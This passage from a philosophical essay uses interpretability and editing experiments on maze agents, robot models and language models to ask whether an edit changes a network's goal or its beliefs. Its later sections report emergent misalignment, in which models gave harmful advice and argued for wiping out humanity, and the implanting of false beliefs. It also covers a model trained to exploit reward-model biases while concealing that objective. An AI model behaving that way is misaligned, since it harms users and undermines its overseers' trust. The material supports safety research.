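The first experiment was the replacement test described earlier. Copying activations from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move more often if that maze had its cheese somewhere else. As a control, Mini and colleagues copied the activations of eleven other channels, chosen at random. Averaged over all open squares, this changed the move probabilities by 0.60% when the cheese positions matched and by 0.54% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place, so the position of the cheese made no clear difference. For the tracking channels, the corresponding changes were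 0.88% and 1.26%.

The mouse went to the cheese position copied from the other maze when that position was near the top-right corner. When it was far from the corner, at the bottom right for example, the mouse usually ignored it and headed for the top right. Similarly, the mouse is less likely to pursue real cheese that is far from the corner.

The second experiment was simpler. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one channel to 5.5 at a chosen position. In many mazes the mouse then went to the matching square and ignored the actual cheese, although some squares were out of reach of this method. To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of 100 mazes and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n correct steps on the direct path:

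P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The average scores given earlier, 0.647 for one edited channel and 0.695 for all eleven (with a smaller value of 1.0 in each), look close because they are averages per step. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time with one channel edited and 2.6% with all eleven. Real paths mix easy and difficult steps, and a mouse that takes a detour can still arrive, so these percentages only illustrate how the score works. The edits made the mouse more likely to reach a target at every distance from its usual route, though real cheese worked better.

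In a third experiment, Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first. Subtracting this vector while the mouse was at the decision square made moves towards the cheese much less likely across 100 mazes. Adding it did not affect those moves. They also made a "top-right vector" by comparing the original maze with a version in which an open path led further up into the corner. Adding that vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went further into the corner.

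### A new goal or a false belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as part of the network's representation of its goal, and the edits as ways of retargeting it. The edits change where the mouse goes, but the channels respond to the position of the cheese, so writing a value into them may only give the network false information. A person who wants a coffee will also walk somewhere else if someone tells her that the café has moved, though she still wants coffee.

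Several results fit this reading. The mouse treats a false signal from a distant square much as it treats distant cheese. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect on the mouse's moves as deleting the cheese from the image. A vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, as expected if the vector meant "cheese here" and not "pursue cheese". Adding the vector failed to make the mouse keener, as it should have if the vector strengthened a desire. If the vector instead signals where the cheese is, adding it only repeats information the network already has. But the signal's effect might have a ceiling, which would also explain this failure, and in at least one maze subtracting the vector did not have the same effect as hiding the cheese.

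The top-right vector looks more like a change in what the mouse pursues, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. However, they obtained it from two mazes with different layouts, so it may only carry the information that a path leads further into the corner. The mouse would then follow that path because it was already inclined to go there.

Behaviour at a single choice cannot settle the matter. Suppose the mouse heads for whichever option has the larger product v × p, where v is how strongly the network pursues something and p is how strongly its information indicates that the thing is there. With invented numbers, the choice between the cheese and the corner might look like this:

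| | v for cheese | p for cheese | Cheese: v × p | Corner: v × p | Mouse goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2 | Cheese |
| Edit to information | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Corner |
| Edit to goal | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | Corner |

The two edits lead to the same product and the same move. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a second behaviour that uses the information for another purpose. She could freeze the layers up to the eleven channels and train the later layers to avoid cheese. If the mouse then fled from a false signal, that would be good evidence that the channels carry information that can serve either goal, but it would not prove that the original network kept information and goal apart.

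On Millikan's account, a state that leads straight to action can describe and direct at once, as the hen's food call does. If the cheese signal is such a state, an edit that moves it changes both the description and the instruction, so the question of which one really changed has no answer.

"The goal" is also ambiguous. A network with the general goal of reaching cheese has, in each maze, the particular goal of reaching the square where the cheese is. A false signal changes the particular goal by changing the network's information, but leaves the general goal the same. Moving the real cheese does the same, and nobody would say that this gives the network new values. The molecularist and both atomists in the table were describing the general goal when they called the false signal a false belief, so the success of these edits does not count against them. A stronger test of their views would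 be an edit that made the mouse pursue something else while keeping the network's information about cheese intact.

### Swapping one word in a robot's instruction

Robots that follow written instructions seem to offer a more direct way to edit a goal. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and a sentence and produces movements for a robot arm. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) edited one such model, π0.5, in a simulated kitchen. One scene has two identical black bowls, one on the stove and one on a wooden cabinet, and the instruction specifies which one to put on a plate.

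They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes activations as a list of latents. For each of the two places, they picked the 16 latents that responded most selectively to its name. While the robot read the instruction about the stove, they left the text unchanged but set the "stove" latents to zero and turned on the "wooden cabinet" latents, only at the position of the word "stove". With this edit in the first layer, the robot picked up the bowl on the cabinet in 20 of 20 runs. Swapping in the same number of random latents never had this effect.

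The method was less reliable elsewhere. For the opposite swap, from the cabinet to the stove, editing 16 latents succeeded in only 8 of 20 runs, but editing a larger set succeeded in all 20. In a scene with groceries, editing 16 latents redirected the robot from soup to salad dressing in 20 runs, and editing the larger set never did. In another scene, a swap from cream cheese to soup worked in 19 runs, but random edits also worked in 5 to 14, so that result is weak evidence about the chosen latents. Perales Valdes and Garg had also selected scenes where the robot mostly failed without an instruction. In the two-bowl tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction, evidently by relying on what it saw.

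In 89% of the runs where the robot did not complete the new task, it completed the original one, so the edits seldom damaged its skills or left it without a goal. In the five scenes where swapping 16 latents worked best, removing the latents for the original word without adding new ones redirected the robot in at most one of 20 runs. The redirection therefore depended on the specific content the edit added.

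Adding a fixed vector for the difference between the two words, at twice its natural size, redirected the robot in 8 to 10 out of 10 runs, so sparse autoencoders were not necessary. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The depth of the edit matters more. When Perales Valdes and Garg copied in the activations of the other word, the robot could still change course up to layer 6 if the words named places, but only up to layer 2 if they named objects. When they also copied the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, the edit worked up to layer 13. This suggests that information about the task spreads from the word to the image positions through the layers, so a later edit to the word alone comes too late.

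An edit in the first layer is hardly different from changing the written word. A waiter given a forged order slip will bring fish instead of soup, but he still wants to serve what the customer ordered. Similarly, the robot might have the general goal of carrying out its instruction, and the edit might give it a false belief about what the instruction is. That belief would then give it a new particular goal, to move the bowl on the cabinet.

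A result in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) makes it doubtful that the robot has such a general goal. When told not to do a task, a version of π0.5 did it anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs. A waiter who brought soup to everyone who said "no soup" would not be trying to serve what people ordered. The words may just select one of the tasks the robot learned in training. If so, the edit need not mislead the robot about anything, and it makes more sense to say that the edit changes the goal directly.

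A strict holist would call either description incomplete, since the edit also changes much else in the network. When Perales Valdes and Garg made their swap in the first layer, a median of 397 other latents switched on or off, compared with 124 when they replaced the word itself. The robot still did the new task about as well as when it was instructed to do it. A graded holist could reply that most of those changes were small, and a molecularist could reply that they were incidental.

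### Restoring a task and replaying one

Grant and colleagues also tested whether an edit could supply a task where the instruction gave none. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, in scenes that allowed several tasks. They then edited the activations at the positions of the instruction, in one layer of the part of the network that processes images and text. For π0.5 the robot completed the chosen task this often:

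| Condition | Successful runs out of 150 |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler only | 12 |
| Filler, with activations copied from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, with one direction added at every position | 113 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, with the direction for another task | 2 |

Edits of this kind worked in four of the five models tested. The fifth, which has no separate part for images and text, succeeded in 8 of 30 runs with an edit and 6 of 30 without one.

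The copied activations restored almost all of the instruction's normal effect, and the single direction restored most of it. This is strong evidence that the edited states help select the task. But those states came from runs with the true instruction in the same scene, so the edit restored a task the network could already carry out there. As Grant and colleagues point out, the experiment did not test whether the edit could override a competing instruction. If the text said "open the drawer" and the edit favoured the stove, the robot might follow the text, the edit or neither. The swap by Perales Valdes and Garg comes closer to such a test, but it replaces part of the competing instruction inside the network, so the instruction and the edit do not compete at full strength.

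In another experiment, Grant and colleagues did override an instruction, using a different kind of edit. They recorded the activations in the late layers that generate movement while a real robot arm did one of two tasks, then replayed them while the arm had instructions for the other. The tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With no replay, or with random activations of the same size, it did so in 1 of 97 runs.

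To test whether the replay had given the robot the goal of the recorded task, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on empty air. Without the replay, the arm went to the object's new position.

This is the robot's equivalent of moving the cheese, and it gives a clearer result than the maze did. The replayed activations guided the arm to a place regardless of where the object was. The replay seems to have changed only the robot's behaviour, by replacing its movements after some earlier part of the network had selected a task. It does not seem to have given the robot the goal of reaching that place, because an agent with a goal normally adjusts its means when circumstances change, and the arm did not correct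 its movement when its hand closed on nothing.

In the same network, researchers can also read a task from activations that do not control it. In late layers of π0.5, Grant and colleagues found 20 dimensions out of 1,024 from which a classifier could tell four tasks apart with about 72% accuracy. When they replaced those dimensions with values from another task, the robot still completed its original task every time in three of five pairs of tasks. Replacing all 1,024 dimensions made it fail completely in four of the five pairs. A covariation atomist might say that the 20 dimensions represent the task, since they vary with it. But if the robot still pursues the same task after they are changed, they at most record the goal and do not make the robot pursue it.

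## When a narrow change to a language model spreads

When the edits to the robots worked, they usually swapped one task for another. Fine-tuning a language model can have much wider effects, including on answers about subjects missing from the new training examples. Holism is a claim about what gives a state its content, and a change can spread for reasons unrelated to content. The spread therefore doesn't necessarily support holism, though a holist might think it does because changing one part of the network seems to change many others.

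### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) took language models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples from GPT-4o: instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make quick money, and arguments for wiping out humanity.

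As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The harmful answers on other subjects largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code cannot explain the spread on their own. The main difference between the two sets of examples was the apparent intention behind them.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf then compares two explanations for the spread. The first is that bad examples are evidence about their author. Someone who gives reckless medical advice would probably give reckless financial advice too, so a model that has learned to track who is writing starts to write like a reckless person on every subject.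 The second is that the training algorithm changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour.

### Removing and adding a persona

Nadaf looked for a representation of the speaker in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations should reflect the description of the speaker.

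For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, in a 5,120-dimensional space, that best captured these differences. Each set of four directions defines a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. Most of what they shared lay outside the corresponding subspaces for writing style and topic.

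If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, removing it from an activation vector h gives

h′ = h − UUᵀh.

This leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Adding a vector v from the subspace with strength α gives

h′ = h + αv.

Nadaf tried both operations, with a random subspace or vector as a control each time:

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers | Control |
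|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, with nothing removed | 27.7% | |
| Subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Subspace added to the original model, at increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% | No misalignment |
| Subspace removed from the model after fine-tuning | Reduced by about a third | No reduction |

Nadaf defined the subspace before any fine-tuning, so it does not just describe a model that was already misaligned. The results are good evidence that a small structure, already present in the original model, can spread a change from one subject to many. Removing the subspace after the misalignment had formed left about two thirds of the misalignment, so other parts of the network may help to express it by then. Nadaf adds that removal may instead be less effective at that stage.

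Three later edits to the weights failed to remove the disposition. In one, Nadaf removed the subspace from weights that write to the activations, then added the persona vector to the activations again. The preference for misaligned responses returned at the same strength α as in the unedited model. All three edits used the same method to choose which directions in the weights to change, so another method might succeed. Nadaf also judged these edits by the probabilities the model gave to fixed responses and did not test the text it generated freely.

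The study has other limits. Nadaf is an independent researcher and made all the measurements on one model. Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to produce. The score for giving bad advice on the trained subject fell from 0.902 to zero. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, which partly explains why both changed together. But the intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give bad advice at all, or from representing any bad character.

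The model's written answers also did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. Models that Nadaf fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the security-course version. The expected contrast appeared only in a more sensitive measure of the first training step, which pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned responses with insecure code than with the course version.

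### Shared components and uneven effects

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on bad recommendations about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far a head's output moved the original model's activations towards a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be 5³/368², or about 0.001. Some heads may tend to rank highly in any such test, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

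They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The selected heads seem to account for much of the change, but not all of it. This test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

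The change also affects the answers to some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations that each test question produced before the narrow fine-tuning. From these they could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmful the answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for test questions in much the same directions as those for the training questions. The shifts tended to be more alike where the activations had overlapped more before fine-tuning, at least at the last word or symbol of the question.

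All of these rates depend on how a judge, usually another language model, scores the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. For a model that others had fine-tuned on legal data, the rate was 27% if only scores below 30 counted as misaligned, and 42% if scores of exactly 30 also counted.

Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmless examples of unpopular tastes in art and music, and still found misaligned answers 5.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on harmless answers with a scatological theme led to a rate of 4.5%. Low rates are therefore weak evidence that bad examples taught a model to be bad. Nadaf's main contrast is harder to explain this way, because with the same judge the rate was 27.5% with a random subspace removed and 0.0% with the persona subspace removed.

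A single rate can also hide which behaviours changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always misbehaves in that way. The average score was 0.565 for the most affected model and 0.001 for the least affected.

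Training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used, but the score for discrimination rose to 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of these differences might not recur in a second run. If they do, a single shared persona that varies only in strength cannot fully explain them. Different kinds of training may change different shared states, or the effects of one state may depend on others.

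### Why spread is not evidence for holism

If training on medical advice changes a model's financial advice, it does not follow, as a holist might argue, that the states behind each get their content partly from the other. A power cut turns off every lamp in a house, but no lamp needs the others in order to be a lamp. One thing can also depend constitutively on another without either affecting the other. A man becomes an uncle as soon as his sister has a child, even if she lives abroad and he has not heard the news.

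The same distinction applies to a network. Let m be how careful its medical advice is and f how careful its financial advice is. In one possible network, a shared state s affects both:

m = s + a,

f = s + b,

where a and b are separate adjustments for the two subjects. Suppose s is 1 and both adjustments are 0. If training on bad medical advice lowers s to −1, then m and f both fall to −1. The change has spread to finance although neither m nor f affects the other.

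In a second possible network, financial advice depends directly on medical advice:

f = m + b.

Lowering m to −1 again lowers f to −1. To tell the networks apart, a researcher could hold s at 1 and make only the medical advice worse. In the first network, she could lower a to −2, which would lower m to −1 and leave f at 1. In the second network, f would still fall. Even that fall would show only that one state causes changes in another, so the holist would need a further argument that the link helps to fix their contents.

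A molecularist can accept the first network. If s is a constitutive part of the model's goal of helping its users, one change to s changes that goal on every subject, even if all the goal's other roles are incidental. An atomist can say that s represents a kind of speaker because of its relation to such speakers in the training text. Fine-tuning would then change how active s is, but not what it represents.

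Nadaf came close to holding s fixed by removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning. The broad misalignment disappeared, as the first network predicts, but so did the bad advice on the trained subject. That left no narrow change to spread by another route. A decisive test would need a model that learned to give bad medical advice while s stayed the same, and none of Nadaf's methods produced one.

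The unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found does not settle the matter either. A graded holist would expect a change to affect closely related states more, but a shared state can also affect some subjects more than others. If f were 0.2s + b, lowering s from 1 to −1 would reduce f by only 0.4.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning changes the model's goals or its view of which character it is playing. An actor given a new part may say cruel things without becoming cruel. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) discusses the related view that language models simulate many agents and have no single set of beliefs of their own. On this view, the reckless adviser would have bad goals, but the network's general tendency to continue in character would stay the same.

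Researchers cannot easily settle this by looking inside the model. Gupta and colleagues tested two existing probes trained to detect deception from a model's activations. On four kinds of honest text, including sarcasm and an actor's rehearsed lines, the probes wrongly classified the text as deceptive 87% to 100% of the time.

### What an edit to a belief should change

Sometimes a change should spread. If a model learns that a woman attended a different university, it may have reason to revise its guess about her occupation. Hase and colleagues argue that it is often hard to specify how far such revisions should go. If someone edits a model to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, the edit alone does not determine whether both are American, both are Canadian or both come from somewhere else. People also judge a surprising claim partly by its source, but a researcher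 who changes a model's weights normally supplies only the claim, without that context.

Hase and colleagues therefore created an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They generated sentences about people and other things, and made some facts depend on others, so that education affected occupation. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on these sentences. They also fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence, and treated it as an ideal reasoner. For someone who may have attended any university u, the probability of an occupation is

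P(occupation) = Σᵤ P(occupation | u) P(u).

For example, suppose that 60% of one university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the probability that the woman graduated from there rises from 2% to 95%, the probability that she is a politician should rise from 11% to 57.5%.

After Hase and colleagues edited a tiny language model, it completed the edited sentences correctly every time. But when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model answered correctly only 1% of the time. The edits also didn't raise the probability the model assigned to the same claim followed by "is true". Because the study tested only one editing method on a tiny model, it doesn't show how well newer methods work on large models.

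The calculation gives another reason not to infer holism from spread. The model's confidence about the university changes, but the probability of each occupation given each university, which is the inferential link between them, stays the same. A change in one belief can therefore affect many others without changing the links between them, and even a strict holist who identifies content with those links would have to say that every belief had kept its content. Hase and colleagues mention W. V. Quine and Joseph Ullian's "web of beliefs", in which people can give up any belief but hold on to the central ones more firmly. This is a view about how people respond to evidence, and a belief can have a place in such a web without getting its content from all the rest.

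A failure to spread does not refute holism either. If a model names the new university but draws no conclusions from it, a holist can say that the edit changed the model's answer without giving it the belief a person would express with the same words. A molecularist can agree if some of the missing inferences are constitutive of that belief.

### Beliefs that survive a challenge

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measured how deeply a model holds an implanted belief. The researchers tested whether the model used the belief in related tasks, whether it kept the belief when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter model. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

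They compared three methods:

- Prompts that asserted the claim led the model to use it in related tasks, but the model often gave it up under pressure.
- Targeted edits to the weights seldom affected related tasks at all.
- Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted often produced a belief that did both. The model would write code for a smart oven with the wrong temperature, and usually defended the claim through four rounds of debate with another model.

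The documents worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get similar results by training a model to take facts in its prompt for granted. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the beliefs when someone challenged them over several turns.

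In a separate test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to find any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have relied on a trace of this. In the terms used here, the probes may have detected a difference between vehicles without a difference in content.

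The edited model recommends the wrong temperature when asked for a recipe. As with the maze network's shortcut, a molecularist or an atomist can say the model still aims to provide a good recipe, while a strict holist must say its goal is new. But Slocum and colleagues studied isolated beliefs about facts, and they say implanting values or larger belief systems may be different.

### A model that aims to please reward models

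Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to produce whatever reward models favour, an objective it would not readily reveal. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents.

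This last result suggests a general goal that combines with beliefs about what reward models favour, since separate habits for each trained bias would not explain it. In the maze example, pleasing reward models corresponds to reaching the cheese, and adding chocolate corresponds to reaching the square where the cheese happens to be.

Suppose the model now comes to believe that reward models give lower scores to recipes with chocolate, and stops adding chocolate. Marks and colleagues did not ask how this would affect the content of its goal, so the verdicts below extend the philosophers' views. These verdicts depend partly on whether the new belief comes from a prompt or from further training.

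| Answer | New belief from a prompt | New belief from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | Same goal, since the weights and all possible causes and effects stay the same | New goal, since some of its links to other states change |
| Graded holism | Same goal | Similar goal, to a degree that depends on which links change |
| Molecularism | Same goal, if only the general link to beliefs about reward models is constitutive | Same goal, on the same condition |
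| Covariation atomism | Same goal, if the state still tracks what reward models favour | Same goal, on the same condition |
| Training-history atomism | Same goal, since its history is the same | Same goal, unless the new training selects the state for something else |

A strict holist has to say that the model's goal changes when fine-tuning puts a fact into its weights, but not when a prompt supplies the same fact. This is awkward, because the model could leave out the chocolate for the same reason in both cases. The holist can reply that a prompt's effect is temporary while fine-tuning lasts, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter to what the model is aiming at.

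Graded holism gives a more moderate answer when only a few beliefs change. Suppose the goal has one link of strength 5 to the general idea of what reward models favour, and 50 links of strength 1 to particular preferences. If fine-tuning replaces one of the 50 with a new link of the same strength, the cosine similarity between the old and new goals is 74/75, about 0.99. If it replaces all 50, the similarity falls to 25/75, about 0.33. The graded holist would have to call the goals very different, although the model is still trying to give reward models whatever they favour. A much stronger general link would avoid this result, but the holist would need a reason to make the link that strong.

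The molecularist has the simplest account, because the general link explains both why the model added chocolate and why it stopped. This also makes the link a good candidate for a constitutive role on Horwich's criterion. But if the model kept adding chocolate after its belief had changed, adding chocolate would look like a separate goal or a habit. A researcher would first have to confirm that the belief had changed, using tests like those of Slocum and colleagues. A prompt might not change the belief for long enough, since the model could return to its old belief halfway through a conversation.

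Atomists have more trouble saying what the goal was. If the documents were wrong about reward models, the state behind the goal tracked what the documents described, not what reward models actually favour. A covariation atomist could reply that the state would respond to better evidence about real reward models, just as someone can have the concept of democracy and be wrong about which countries are democracies. The training-history atomist faces a version of the problem with the cheese and the corner. Training rewarded answers that showed the listed biases, which were also the answers that reward models supposedly favoured, so the history does not clearly determine which description fits the goal.

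Another change of belief could help distinguish the candidate goals. Suppose a researcher convinced the model that its developers had replaced all reward models with human raters who had different tastes. If the model began to cater to the raters, its goal may have been to get high scores from whoever gave them. If it continued to follow the supposed tastes of reward models, those tastes would seem to matter to it apart from any score. If it stopped exploiting biases altogether, it may have aimed to please reward models in particular and concluded that none were left.
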